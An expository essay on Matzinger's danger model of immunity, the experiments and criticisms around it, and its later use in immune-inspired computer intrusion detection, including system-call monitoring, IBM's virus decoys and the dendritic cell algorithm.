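The argument for the danger model begins with foreign matter that the body leaves alone. Food, gut bacteria and the fetus were familiar examples. Matzinger added silicone, well-boiled bone and isolated haptens, which are small molecules that provoke no response unless they attach to something larger. *How tissue injury alarms the immune system*, a 2012 review, notes that toothbrushing often lets bacteria into the blood without causing sepsis, though quick, quiet clearance by the immune system would also explain that.

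Matzinger's second premise is that immune cells also respond to the body itself. Healthy people carry antibodies against their own DNA and against keratin, a protein in skin. Researchers can immunise normal T cells against myelin basic protein, which is part of the sheath around nerves. Matzinger admits that she used to explain such findings away, for instance by supposing that the antibodies bound too weakly to matter in a living body. She came to think that the immune system distinguishes only "some self from some non-self", and that a theory has to explain which self and which non-self.

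Her third premise is that antigen-presenting cells, most probably dendritic cells, start immune responses by supplying costimulation. Because these cells display the body's own proteins as well as those of microbes, many immunologists thought that costimulation could not keep the body tolerant of itself. Matzinger instead concluded that foreignness does not control the response, because the cells that do control it can't recognise foreignness.

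The last premise is that injured tissue activates the antigen-presenting cells.

Only the fourth premise separates the danger model from its rivals. The first two show that origin alone can't predict a response, but they don't favour danger over any other extra condition, and defenders of the self/nonself theory could accept both. The third is compatible with Janeway's answer, because a dendritic cell with receptors for bacterial molecules can detect at least one kind of foreignness.

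### From a burst cell to a T cell

Discover illustrates the model with a chickenpox infection in the skin.

1. The virus bursts a skin cell, which spills viral proteins, skin proteins and other contents into the tissue.
2. The spilled molecules activate a nearby dendritic cell. It takes up some of the debris and crawls towards the nearest lymph node.
3. On the way, the dendritic cell produces costimulatory molecules on its surface. In the node it displays fragments of both viral and skin proteins.
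4. T cells that bind any of these fragments also receive costimulation. They multiply and leave to kill cells that display the same fragment.
5. After a short period of killing, the T cells return to rest. To kill again, they need both the antigen and costimulation.

Some of the T cells in step 4 will bind skin proteins and kill a few healthy skin cells. Once these T cells are at rest, though, nearly every cell that displays their antigen is an ordinary skin cell, which can't costimulate them. In Matzinger's scheme, a resting T cell that binds its antigen without costimulation dies. T cells that bind the virus are more likely to survive, because they gather near the infection, where activated dendritic cells are common. When the virus is gone, no tissue displays their antigen, and some of them survive as memory cells.

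Under the model, then, skin is protected because it is abundant and permanent, and a large, long-lasting foreign tissue should be protected too. Matzinger points to experiments in which rats received whole livers from genetically different donors. The recipients' lymphocytes filled the new liver as they do in a normal rejection, but the attack faded after a few weeks and the rats became tolerant. Matzinger thinks this happened because the liver regenerates but the donor's antigen-presenting cells inside it do not, so eventually only cells that can't costimulate still display the foreign molecules.

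Cells also die constantly in a healthy body, and the model has to explain why these deaths don't set off an immune attack. In orderly death, or apoptosis, a cell shrivels and displays signals that lead a macrophage to eat it before its contents escape. In violent death, or necrosis, the cell's outer membrane breaks and its contents spill out. Pradeu and Cooper note, however, that apoptotic cells can also leak if they aren't cleared quickly.

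Matzinger suggested two kinds of alarm. A stressed cell might make special proteins that activate dendritic cells, but a virus could evade this alarm by blocking production of the proteins. Alternatively, the alarm might be any molecule that normally stays inside cells. This alarm would work even if the cell died too fast to make anything new, and a pathogen could hardly get rid of a molecule that was essential to life.

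She also described a simpler version of the model, in which dendritic cells are always ready to costimulate and danger plays no part. T cells that bind the body's tissues would still die when they met those tissues, so only responses to foreign antigens would last. Her account of how T cells become tolerant therefore does not depend on her claim about damage, and evidence for the first is not necessarily evidence for the second.

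### The newborn mice of 1996

Matzinger presented her view as a perspective that could not be refuted and did not immediately suggest new experiments, but her essay makes several predictions. One concerned the newborn mice that Medawar's group had made tolerant of foreign cells. Matzinger thought the injected cells caused this tolerance, whereas immunologists usually attributed it to the immaturity of the newborns' T cells. Most spleen or bone marrow cells can't costimulate a T cell that has never met its antigen, so by her account a large injection would kill the newborn's few T cells before they met a dendritic cell. She predicted that the newborns would respond if researchers removed the B and T cells from the injection.

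In March 1996 *Science* published three papers on newborn mice. For one, Matzinger's group injected newborn females with cells from males of the same inbred strain. Female T cells can attack H-Y, an antigen found only in males. Newborns that received ordinary male spleen cells became tolerant of H-Y, as expected. Others received 100,000 purified male dendritic cells, and in a representative experiment all eight grew up with T cells that killed male cells.

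The dendritic cells might have survived until the mice matured and then immunised adult T cells. To test this, the team gave some mice dendritic cells on day 1 and, on day 7, a dose of ordinary male cells that normally induces tolerance. Of 53 mice, 35 kept their ability to kill male cells, while littermates that had not received dendritic cells became tolerant. The first injection had therefore immunised the mice within a week of birth.

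The team also made adults tolerant by increasing the dose. An injection of five million spleen cells gives a newborn about 100 for each of its T cells. An adult has about 2,000 times as many T cells, so the same injection gives it fewer than one spleen cell for every ten T cells. Adults that received 500 million spleen cells, or about five per T cell, did not develop effective killer cells.

In *Induction of TH1 and TH2 Immunity in Neonatal Mice*, Forsthuber, Yip and Lehmann (1996) repeated the classic method for making newborn mice tolerant of a protein. They found a vigorous response of a different type, TH2, which mainly supports antibodies rather than killer cells. This complicates the result from Matzinger's group, who measured killing, because a loss of killing could mean either that the relevant T cells had died or that the response had switched to TH2.

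The third paper, *Induction of protective CTL responses in newborn mice by a murine retrovirus* (Sarzotti, Robbins and Hoffman, 1996), varied the dose of a mouse leukaemia virus. Earlier work had shown that the virus caused neurological disease in newborns at a dose that three-week-old mice could fight off. Newborns have fewer T cells, so the researchers gave them a much lower dose. The low dose produced protective killer cells, while a high dose produced a type 2 response that did not protect them.

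The three papers are strong evidence against the idea that newborn T cells can only become tolerant. In each case the antigen was equally foreign whatever the outcome, which depended on how the mouse encountered it. The papers are much weaker evidence for the danger model. Matzinger's group never varied the amount of damaged tissue. They supplied purified dendritic cells kept overnight with a growth factor, and any theory that requires costimulation predicts roughly what they found. The virus experiment fits the danger model slightly poorly, since the larger and presumably more harmful dose produced the less useful response.

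### Damage molecules

A more direct test is whether damaged cells activate dendritic cells when no microbe is present. In 1999 Stefania Gallucci, Matzinger and a colleague reported that they do. Stressed, virus-infected and necrotic cells activated dendritic cells, whereas healthy and apoptotic cells did not. Researchers then looked for the molecules responsible, which they now call damage-associated molecular patterns, or DAMPs. Pradeu and Cooper review many candidates, including these:

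| Molecule | Normal role in a cell | Evidence that it acts as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Heat shock proteins | Help other proteins fold | Necrotic but not apoptotic cells release them, and they activated dendritic cells in experiments |
| Uric acid | Waste product | Injured cells release it, and it makes dendritic cells mature |
| HMGB1 | Binds DNA | Necrotic but not apoptotic cells release it, and it starts inflammation |
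| F-actin | Part of the cell's internal skeleton | The receptor DNGR-1 recognises it when a dying cell exposes it |
| Interleukin-33 | Signalling protein | Necrotic cells release it, and it acts directly on killer T cells that fight viruses |

Some early evidence for the danger model came from uric acid. In 2003 Yan Shi and colleagues reported that injured cells release it and that it causes dendritic cells to mature. When they injected mice with uric acid and an antigen together, the mice produced a much stronger killer T cell response to the antigen. The same group later found that eliminating uric acid weakened the killer T cell response to an antigen on transplanted cells and, in a mouse model of diabetes, made T cells that attack the body multiply less. Together, the experiments show that added uric acid can strengthen an immune response and that the body's own uric acid contributes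 to one.

The evidence for heat shock proteins proved less convincing. Bacterial molecules easily contaminate laboratory preparations, and even a trace of one, lipopolysaccharide, can activate immune cells, so some experiments may have measured a response to contamination instead of damage. Other studies found that certain heat shock proteins calm inflammation. Grace Chen and Gabriel Nuñez, who had reviewed the field, conceded in 2011 that the evidence for heat shock proteins as DAMPs was "weak at best".

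Hajime Kono and Kenneth Rock proposed four criteria to avoid such mistakes. A DAMP should work when highly purified, its effect should not come from microbial contamination, and it should be active at concentrations that occur in real injury or disease. Ideally, removing or blocking it should also stop dead cells from having their usual effect. Kono and Rock admitted that the candidates known in 2008 rarely met all four. Inflammatory cells also secrete HMGB1, so its presence doesn't prove that any cell has burst.

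### Responses without damage

In 2000 the immunologist Russell Vance objected that some microbial molecules set off a response without any accompanying damage. This matters because the danger model is supposed to cover every immune response. Matzinger returned to her case in *The danger model* (2002), and Pradeu and Cooper set out the predictions of the three theories from that paper:

| What the immune system meets | Self/nonself | Janeway's theory | Danger model |
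|---|---|---|---|
| Self, harmless | No response | No response | No response |
| Self, dangerous | No response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, harmless, no microbial pattern | Response | No response | No response |
| Nonself, harmless, with microbial pattern | Response | Response | No response |
| Nonself, dangerous, no microbial pattern | Response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, dangerous, with microbial pattern | Response | Response | Response |

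Vance's cases belong in the fourth row, where the danger model predicts no response. A defender of the model could reply that the microbial molecules are themselves danger signals. *Danger signals* (Gallucci and Matzinger, 2001) includes them, listing signals that pathogens make alongside those from injured tissue. This deals with the counterexamples but leaves almost nothing in the fourth row, since hardly anything with a microbial pattern would then count as harmless. It also removes much of the difference between the danger model and Janeway's theory.

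Vance also questioned whether damage comes before the immune response. Immune cells cause much of the damage in an infection, so damage may accompany a response without having started it. Macrophages are usually among the first cells to release inflammatory signals, and something must have activated them. If every response both required and caused damage, an immune reaction ought to continue indefinitely.

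Matzinger's scheme partly addresses this last point. Activated T cells soon die or return to rest, and those that attack healthy tissue are more likely to meet cells that can't costimulate them than cells that can. But this safeguard works only while most of the tissue is intact, and it doesn't explain what activated the first macrophage.

Inflammation may not be enough to trigger an immune response. Pradeu and Cooper cite work by Olivier Joffre and colleagues in which inflammatory signals alone did not lead dendritic cells to produce a functional T cell response. This leaves open whether a more direct sign of damage would have worked.

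### Transplants, tumours and gut bacteria

The danger model has to explain why the immune system would treat a transplanted liver as dangerous when it saves the recipient's life. According to Discover, Matzinger replies that the danger comes from the surgery. Cutting out and reattaching an organ injures it and activates the donor's dendritic cells, which travel to the recipient's lymph nodes and display foreign MHC molecules with costimulation. The survival of grafts stripped of the donor's white blood cells suggests that the dendritic cells matter, and an experiment by Kevin Lafferty's group adds some good evidence. The group gave mice stripped thyroid or pancreas grafts and injected fresh antigen-presenting cells from the donor strain at about the same time. The mice rapidly rejected the grafts.

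Pradeu and Cooper object that the body does not reject a patient's own skin when surgeons cut and reattach it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a patient's T cells already tolerate most of what the patient's own dendritic cells display, so the injury has few T cells to activate. But this answer relies on a graft's foreignness to explain why so many T cells can bind it, though injury may still explain when they attack.

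Two other cases also count against the claim about surgery. In 2000, Adam Bingaman and colleagues reported vigorous graft rejection in the absence of danger. In the wild, colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* reject one another when they meet, without any surgery. Transplant specialists still had their own reasons to take injury seriously. In *The danger theory in view of the injury hypothesis* (2012), Land and Messmer answered Pradeu and Cooper by recalling their own "injury hypothesis", developed with colleagues in the mid-1990s. An injury could make rejection more likely without being necessary for it.

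In 1994 Matzinger predicted that the immune system would ignore a growing tumour until its cells began to die violently. She argued that the cells are healthy before then and send out no alarm signals. She later presented this prediction as an advantage of the danger model over rival theories. Researchers have since contradicted it by finding that the immune system responds to tumours and eliminates many of them.

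Defenders can say that these tumours do emit damage signals. Some evidence from fruit flies supports this, since tissue damage activates the same signalling pathway in their tumours as in clean wounds. Pradeu and Cooper object that the model was first used to explain why the immune system doesn't respond to tumours, and can now be used to explain why it does. They think altered molecules explain responses to tumours better than damage does. Defenders would need to show that, among tumours with equally altered proteins, those with more damage signals provoke stronger responses.

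Pradeu and Cooper point out that the gut's immune system responds continually to the bacteria there and keeps the response under tight control. This weakens the support that gut bacteria seem to give Matzinger's model because most of them are foreign but harmless. Some bacteria also provoke a strong reaction when they move to another part of the intestine, even if they damage nothing. Nor does the danger model satisfactorily explain what activates regulatory T cells, which do much to restrain the immune response.

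### Defining danger

Pradeu and Cooper's most general criticism is that Matzinger and her colleagues use "danger", "damage", "stress", "injury" and "necrosis" interchangeably, although a cell can die by necrosis without harming the tissue around it. This loose usage makes allergies hard to explain, because pollen is harmless, yet some people's immune systems attack it. If a defender replies that the immune system mistakes pollen for a danger, the only evidence for the mistake is the attack. "Danger" then means whatever triggers a response, and no observation could show the theory to be wrong.

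An immunologist could avoid the circle by defining danger by its effects on tissue, such as broken cell membranes, and measuring these before any response begins. Or she could list damage molecules that meet Kono and Rock's criteria, and predict a response only where they are present. Pradeu and Cooper similarly suggest the name "damage theory" because damage is much easier to define than danger. For pollen, the danger model would then predict that allergic people show signs of injured tissue before their first immune response to it, and researchers could look for those signs.

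Seung-Yong Seong and Matzinger suggested a chemical definition of danger in 2004. Some parts of molecules repel water, and in a healthy cell these parts are usually hidden inside a protein or membrane. They become exposed when a cell breaks. Seong and Matzinger proposed that immune receptors originally evolved to detect these exposed parts, whether they came from the body or from a microbe. This defines danger without referring to the immune response. *Cognitive and Memory Functions in Plant Immunity*, a review from 2020, still judged the molecular nature of danger too poorly characterised to predict whether a response would occur in a particular case.

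Defining danger precisely exposes the model to counterexamples. If danger means measurable tissue damage, immune responses to microbial molecules in the absence of damage refute the claim that every immune response requires danger. The narrower claim, that damage strengthens or permits many responses, still holds up well.

Danger signals are also an imperfect guide to harm. Dendritic cells detect molecules rather than harm to the whole body, just as T cells detect a molecule's shape rather than its origin. A surgeon's cut releases damage molecules even though it helps the patient, and a slow virus may do serious harm while bursting few cells.

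### Sudden change and guarded proteins

In 2013, the philosopher Thomas Pradeu and the immunologists Sébastien Jaeger and Eric Vivier proposed a different criterion. Their discontinuity theory holds that the immune system responds to sudden changes in the molecules it encounters and becomes tolerant of those that are constant or change slowly. An acute infection provokes a response because it introduces many new molecules within days. A slow-growing tumour may escape because its molecules change gradually. Under this theory, the body can tolerate gut bacteria that are always present and still react when some of them suddenly appear in a new place.

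In the discontinuity theory, the trigger for an immune response is closer to unfamiliarity than to foreign origin or harm, but the speed of change also matters. The theory therefore has to specify how fast and how large a change must be. An older experiment that Matzinger discusses shows why this is difficult. Avrion Mitchison gave mice a protein from cow's blood. Repeated tiny doses made them tolerant, as the theory would suggest, but so did a single enormous dose, even though that is about as sudden a change as an experimenter can make.

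Matzinger attributes both results to which cells capture the protein. At very low doses, the B cells whose receptors fit it capture nearly all of it. At very high doses, B cells of every kind take it up, and they far outnumber dendritic cells. In both cases, most T cells meet the protein on B cells, which can't costimulate T cells that haven't encountered it before. At intermediate doses, dendritic cells capture enough to start a response.

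Plants offer a clearer case of detection by effect. Many pathogens inject proteins into plant cells to disable the plant's defences. In the guard model, the plant cell has a protein, called a guard, that monitors one of the pathogen's likely targets. If the pathogen alters the target, the guard sets off a defence, which often includes the death of the infected cell. In thale cress, for example, a protein called RIN4 helps regulate immunity. One bacterial protein cuts RIN4, and the loss of RIN4 activates a guard called RPS2. Another bacterial protein causes a chemical change in RIN4, which activates a guard called RPM1.

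The guard doesn't have to recognise the pathogen itself, so it can detect several unrelated microbes if they tamper with the same target, including microbes that the plant's ancestors never encountered. It can also respond before the cell suffers much damage. But a pathogen can avoid detection by leaving guarded proteins alone, or by altering them in a way that doesn't activate the guard.

*Cognitive and Memory Functions in Plant Immunity* calls the guard and danger theories conceptually similar, but notes that biologists know much more precisely what plants monitor. Biologists can name the guarded protein and the change to it in advance, then test whether that change triggers a response, whereas "danger" in animals has rarely been defined that specifically.

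### The dispute since 2024

Thirty years after Matzinger's essay, *The danger theory of immunity revisited* (2024) presented a more moderate version of the theory, in which an immune response depends on both antigenicity and adjuvanticity. Antigenicity means that T cell receptors or antibodies can recognise the target, and adjuvanticity means that tissue damage produces additional signals. A patient's own injured skin produces damage signals but has little antigenicity, while harmless food is antigenic but does not produce those signals. Matzinger had always required a T cell to bind its antigen as well as receive costimulation, so the proposed mechanism has changed less than the way it is presented. But the review gives more weight to what immune cells can recognise, which depends largely on the sample of molecules they encountered while developing.

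The review also places danger in a hierarchy of safeguards, alongside the death and inactivation of immune cells that bind the body's own molecules. Each safeguard can then cover some failures of the others, and immunologists no longer have to choose one as the whole explanation. This fits the fact that people with defective AIRE or FOXP3 genes develop autoimmune diseases.

Some of the strongest recent evidence for the role of danger signals comes from cancers and viruses that suppress them, which the review describes as a way of evading immune recognition. The danger model can therefore explain tumours better than it could in 1994. A tumour can provoke an immune response when it emits damage signals and escape when it suppresses them, and researchers can test this by measuring or restoring the signals. The review also cites inherited immune defects as support.

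The wider version is also harder to refute. Besides molecules from damaged tissue, the review covers microbial molecules and substances that the nervous and hormonal systems release under stress. If any of these can supply the extra signal, a response without tissue damage no longer counts against the theory. But *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis*, a review from January 2025, still contrasts the danger model with self and nonself, and summarises it as predicting no response without damage. Vance's microbial molecules contradict that stricter claim.

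## Behaviour and danger signals in intrusion detection

In the early 2000s, a British group proposed an intrusion detector, modelled on the danger theory, that would respond to signs of damage on a computer. Other researchers had been detecting intrusions by behaviour since the mid-1990s. Stephanie Forrest's group in New Mexico, which also built LISYS, recorded a program's normal behaviour and looked for any departure from it. At IBM, Jeffrey Kephart's group set out decoy programs and waited for viruses to infect them, so its method detected one specific act that legitimate programs do not need to perform.

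### System calls as self

A running program can do little harm without making system calls, the requests it sends the operating system to read a file, contact another computer or start another program. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defines a program's self as the short sequences of system calls it makes in normal use. These sequences correspond to the protein fragments that T cells bind. The researchers monitored only programs with full control of the computer, which can do the most damage and whose work varies much less than a person's.

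The monitor first builds a table for each program. Suppose a small mail program makes seven calls while handling a message:

open, read, write, close, open, read, close

For each call, the monitor records which call came next and which came after that:

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | write or close |
| read | write or close | close |
| write | close | open |
| close | open | read |

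Now suppose an attacker makes the program start a command shell instead of writing the message, so `exec`, the call that starts another program, replaces `write`. The monitor checks 11 pairs, six of neighbouring calls and five of calls two places apart. Four pairs include `exec`, and none of those is in the table, so about 36% of the pairs are mismatches. A single strange call is easier to notice because it affects several pairs.

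The monitor ignores the details of each call. Opening a user's mailbox and opening the password file both count as `open`.

Forrest and colleagues built a table for sendmail, a widely used mail program, by sending it 112 test messages that covered as many normal uses as they could think of. Sendmail made over 1.5 million calls, but the table needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They also built a table for lpr, a printing program. They then ran four attacks that succeeded, two that failed because the software had been patched, and one ordinary fault. These are the results with sequences of six calls:

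| Event | Outcome | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text to a protected file through sendmail | Attack succeeded | 4.1% |
| Overflowing sendmail's memory (four runs) | Attack succeeded | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Overwriting a file through lpr | Attack succeeded | 1.4% |
| Misusing an old mail alias | Attack succeeded | 0.3% |
| Two attacks on patched software | Attacks failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail accounts forwarding to each other in a loop | Fault, no attacker | 1.8% |

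Every event produced some mismatches, but the number of mismatches was a poor indicator of harm. The mail loop scored about six times as high as the successful attack through the alias. A cutoff high enough to exclude the loop would also have missed that attack and the one on lpr.

### False alarms from a printing program

The 1996 experiments could not measure false alarms, because the researchers had kept adding normal behaviour to the table until nothing normal produced a mismatch. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) also tested the method on real use. This version stored whole sequences of ten calls instead of pairs. It scored each new sequence by the share of positions that differed from the nearest normal sequence, so three differences out of ten gave a score of 0.3.

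The researchers ran five successful attacks against sendmail, lpr and a file-transfer program, and detected all five. Four reached top scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The alias attack again gave the weakest signal, between 0.2 and 0.5.

To test the monitor on real use, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at MIT over two weeks. After training on 700 jobs, the monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Training on 1,400 jobs halved that rate. These rates apply only to one program, lpr, and one attack, because the researchers set the cutoff just low enough to detect the only lpr attack they had. Lowering it to catch attacks with weaker signals would have produced more false alarms.

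Several of the false alarms had identifiable causes. One print job was so large that the disk ran out of space for a log file. In other cases, a file that lpr needed to reach the printing service was missing. Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that such alarms are not really false, since an administrator would want to know about the problem. That is reasonable for a tool meant to keep a computer running well, but for detecting intruders they are still false alarms, and a response designed for an attack could make an ordinary fault worse.

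The researchers deliberately distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour, which is anything the program's code allows. When the disk is full, for example, a program takes a legal but unusual path through its code. Other researchers later built monitors that work out the legal paths from the code itself. According to *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), these monitors eliminate false alarms and the training period, during which an attacker might contaminate the record of normal behaviour. But they miss attacks that use a legal path the program rarely takes, such as a debugging feature an administrator forgot to switch off.

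Researchers also tried more elaborate statistical models of normal behaviour, including neural networks and several kinds of probability model, mostly to reduce false alarms. An early comparison found that results varied more between data sets than between methods, so a low false alarm rate on one program was weak evidence of a low rate on another.

### Slowing programs down

Around 2000, most intrusion detectors sent an alarm to a person, because an automatic response, such as shutting a program down, was too risky when so many alarms were false. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes a system designed to reduce the harm from false alarms rather than their number. The system, pH, is a modification of Linux that monitors every running program and slows down those that behave unusually. Its name stands for process homeostasis, after the way a living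 body keeps its internal conditions steady through many small corrections.

pH counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were unusual. If the count is n, and n is at least 1, it delays each further call by

c × 2^n

where c is a constant that the user chooses. In the experiments, c was 0.04 seconds. One unusual call therefore causes a delay of 0.08 seconds, which few people would notice, and four cause a delay of 0.64 seconds. With ten, each call takes about 41 seconds, and with 20 it takes nearly 12 hours. Long delays also cause network connections to time out, which ends many attacks without anyone deciding to kill the program.

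pH can also refuse to let a program that has recently behaved unusually start another one. Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses on three attacks. A secret password built into a login program produced only a few unusual calls, so the delays slowed the intruder without keeping them out, but the refusal did. The same was true of an attack that overflowed the login program's memory. In the third attack, which used sendmail to exploit a flaw in Linux, refusal had no effect. But one of the sendmail processes made 47 unusual calls, and the resulting delays lasted at least two hours.

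The researchers also used pH on their own computers. Monitoring alone added about 4% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel, a long and demanding job. False alarms caused more trouble. Moving a window or switching desktops could change the behaviour of a clock or battery display enough for pH to slow it down. When pH slowed the program that controls the screen, the user's whole session could freeze. Starting and stopping that program a few times during training prevented most of these problems.

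Slowing a program therefore makes an isolated false alarm nearly harmless, but it doesn't help when one harmless change produces a burst of unusual calls. An attacker could also trigger such a burst to make a useful program unusable. To reduce false alarms, pH can accept a program's new behaviour as normal after a set number of anomalies, which Somayaji and Forrest compare to immune tolerance. Setting this number low makes the computer more comfortable to use but may lead pH to accept an attack as normal.

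### Attacks that keep to normal behaviour

*Mimicry attacks on host-based intrusion detection systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed that an attacker who knows what a monitor treats as normal can pursue a harmful goal using only normal sequences of system calls. This weakness resembles molecular mimicry in immunology.

In their 2008 review, Forrest and colleagues reply that mimicry is harder than it looks. The attacker usually has to insert code into a running program, and some flaws leave too little room for the extra system calls that disguise the attack. The attacker also has to know what is normal on that computer. When the group recorded the same printing program at MIT and at the University of New Mexico, only 29% of the sequences in the MIT record also appeared in the New Mexico record. Forrest and colleagues admit that nobody had thoroughly investigated how well this diversity protects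 computers. They concede that an attacker who can alter a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor that is used as the only defence.

Other attacks keep the order of the calls the same but change their details, for instance by making a program write to the password file instead of its usual file. Monitors can record these details too. One system that did so detected attacks better but ran four to ten times slower.

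Forrest's group said from the start that their method would probably miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the programs involved behave exactly as they do for the real user.

### Decoys for viruses

Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, questioned whether self was the right thing to look for. People constantly install and update software, so a computer that rejected everything unfamiliar would be useless. He argued that the task, for computers and bodies alike, is to separate harmful things from harmless ones. He called the body's use of self as a substitute "a nice hack", which works because the body's chemistry is stable and rejecting something foreign but harmless rarely does it much harm. (This understates the harm, since the body has to tolerate food and gut bacteria.) For software, a false alarm can do more damage than a virus, since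 it may lead someone to delete a program they need. One software maker had sued an antivirus company over a false accusation.

Kephart's system therefore treated a change to a file as a reason to investigate further:

1. One monitor looks for changed or new files, and others look for behaviour typical of viruses.
2. If any of them finds something, a scanner checks whether a known virus is responsible.
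3. If not, the system runs, copies and otherwise handles a set of decoy programs, because many viruses infect whatever programs the computer is using.
4. The system checks the decoys from time to time. A changed decoy almost certainly contains an unknown virus.
5. The system compares the infected decoys, finds the stretches of code that stay the same, and picks one as a signature. Scanners can then use the signature to recognise the virus.

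The decoys work because they have no other purpose. A new word processor is unfamiliar, but it would not normally alter a decoy, whereas a virus spreads by altering programs. The test detects spreading rather than damage, so it would miss a program that deleted the user's files and left the decoys alone. It also misses viruses that are slow to infect anything, so IBM's laboratory put such samples aside and tried them again weeks later.

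Step 5 still needs a record of normal software, because a signature that also occurs in ordinary programs would cause false alarms. Kephart's group collected half a gigabyte of uninfected programs and counted how often short runs of bytes occurred in them. They used these counts to estimate how likely each candidate signature, usually 16 or 24 bytes long, was to appear in a normal program, and chose the least likely one. The estimates were poor, but they ranked the candidates well.

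Over three years, the laboratory's decoys captured samples of more than 2,000 viruses, and the system extracted signatures for about 1,500. Kephart reported that IBM needed only one virus expert working half-time, while some competitors employed a dozen or more.

The system reached the market in stages. In 1995, IBM's antivirus product included a neural network that separated infected programs from clean ones, but the immune system was still a prototype (Kephart, 1995, *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses*). IBM then worked with Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus, on the Digital Immune System, which sent a suspected virus over the internet to an automated centre that analysed it and returned a cure. *Symantec's Norton Antivirus Corporate Edition 7.5*, published by Scoop, is Symantec's announcement of a product that included the system.

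The main gain was speed. When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, Symantec's staff took six hours to produce a cure, and MIT Technology Review reported that IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes. But the commercial design dropped part of the original comparison with biological immunity, because it relied on a central laboratory. Kephart had argued that computers should have their own immune systems instead of relying on a central authority, as people do not wait for a government laboratory to cure each cold.

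### The danger proposal

In papers from 2002 and 2003, Uwe Aickelin and colleagues proposed intrusion detection based on Matzinger's idea that damage starts an immune response. Neither Forrest's monitors nor Kephart's decoys used this idea. As Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross describe the plan in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, the system would collect signals from individual computers and the network, and match them with alerts from existing detectors. It would then sort the alerts into good and bad, as the danger model separates orderly from violent cell death.

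For example, a detector may raise an alert whenever an outside computer probes a company's server. Such probes are common, and most do no harm. The company can probably ignore the alert unless the server starts crashing soon afterwards. A system like this would not have to describe everything normal on the network, so Aickelin and colleagues hoped it would avoid the huge numbers of detectors that made negative selection impractical. They also hoped for fewer false alarms.

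The proposal did not specify the hardest parts, which were the algorithm and the source of the signals. Matzinger's critics said she had defined "danger" loosely, but engineers have to choose something specific for a program to measure. That measurement may still be a poor sign of harm. Crashes, for example, can result from a faulty update, and an intruder can copy a customer database without causing one.

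### The dendritic cell algorithm

Julie Greensmith, a member of the same project, developed the best-known algorithm to come out of it. The dendritic cell algorithm imitates the cells that, in Matzinger's model, decide whether T cells receive costimulation. It works with two streams of information. One consists of the items that the algorithm has to judge, such as the programs active at each moment, which it calls antigens. The other consists of measurements of the computer's condition, which the designer sorts into three kinds. Zekri and Souici-Meslati (2014), in *Immunological Approach for Intrusion Detection*, give an example of each:

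| Signal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Something is definitely wrong | Error messages per second |
| D | Something may be wrong | Network packets per second |
| S | Things are normal | Size of network packets |

P takes its name, PAMP, from the microbial patterns in Janeway's theory, so the algorithm combines Janeway's idea with Matzinger's.

The program keeps a population of artificial cells. Each cell repeatedly collects a few antigens and reads the current signals, from which it calculates three numbers. With the weights that Zekri and Souici-Meslati use, these are

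C = 2P + D + 2S

N = 2S

M = 2P + D − 2S

The cell adds each new set of numbers to its running totals. C determines how long the cell keeps collecting, N is evidence that conditions are normal, and M is evidence that they are not. When the total for C passes the cell's migration threshold, the cell stops collecting. It becomes "mature" if its total for M is at least as large as its total for N, and "semi-mature" otherwise. It then presents every antigen it has collected, and a new cell takes its place.

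Suppose a cell has a threshold of 50, and someone uses the computer to run a port scan, trying many ports on other computers to find out what services they offer. The scan causes many errors and sends many small packets, so P = 10, D = 8 and S = 1. Each reading adds 30 to C, 2 to N and 26 to M. After two readings, C is 60, which is over the threshold, so the cell stops. M is 52 and N is only 4, so the cell is mature. In a quiet period with P = 0, D = 3 and S = 10, each reading adds 23 to C and 20 to N, and subtracts 17 from M. The cell stops after three readings, when C is 69. N is then 60 and M is −51, so the cell is semi-mature.

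Cells have different thresholds, so they sample for different lengths of time. During the scan, a cell with a threshold of 20 would stop after one reading, and a cell with a threshold of 200 after seven. The verdict on a program therefore doesn't depend on a single moment.

An item's final score is the share of its presentations made by mature cells. If ten cells presented a program and eight were mature, its score is 0.8. The user chooses a cutoff above which a program counts as hostile. In the version that Zekri and Souici-Meslati print, the algorithm rounds the score to 0 or 1 by majority, so a program with six mature presentations out of ten gets the same result as one with ten.

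### Port scans and guilt by association

Greensmith and Aickelin tested the algorithm on outgoing port scans in 2007. It detected the scans but also raised some false alarms when the user ran other network programs at the same time.

These false alarms occur because a cell collects whatever is active while it measures errors, with no information about which program caused them. Suppose a user opens a web browser during a scan and closes it before the scan ends. Every cell that collects the browser may also have collected the scanner, so both programs can score 1.0. A browser that runs all day would score much lower, because most of its presentations would come from quiet periods. The method therefore works best when harmless programs are also active at other times. It is weak against an attack whose effects appear long after the responsible program has stopped.

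Critics also objected that the designers choose the signals by hand. Port scans cause errors and small packets, so someone who picks these as signals has already described much of the attack. Detecting port scans this way is weak evidence that the algorithm would detect an attack nobody had in mind. Feng Gu and colleagues responded in 2009 by using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to sort measurements into the three kinds of signal automatically. They reported good results, but their data came from a study of stress in car drivers and contained no intrusions. Principal component analysis also ranks measurements by how much they vary, which is closer to measuring unusualness than harm.

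Many tests of the algorithm, including Zekri and Souici-Meslati's, used KDD Cup 1999, the collection of network records Stibor had used to compare negative selection with statistical methods. The records came from a network simulated in 1998, so by 2014 they were a poor sample of current traffic and attacks. In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of the training records were duplicates. The collection also hardly tests the algorithm's matching of signals with programs, because each record describes one connection and doesn't show which of several programs was running when something went wrong.

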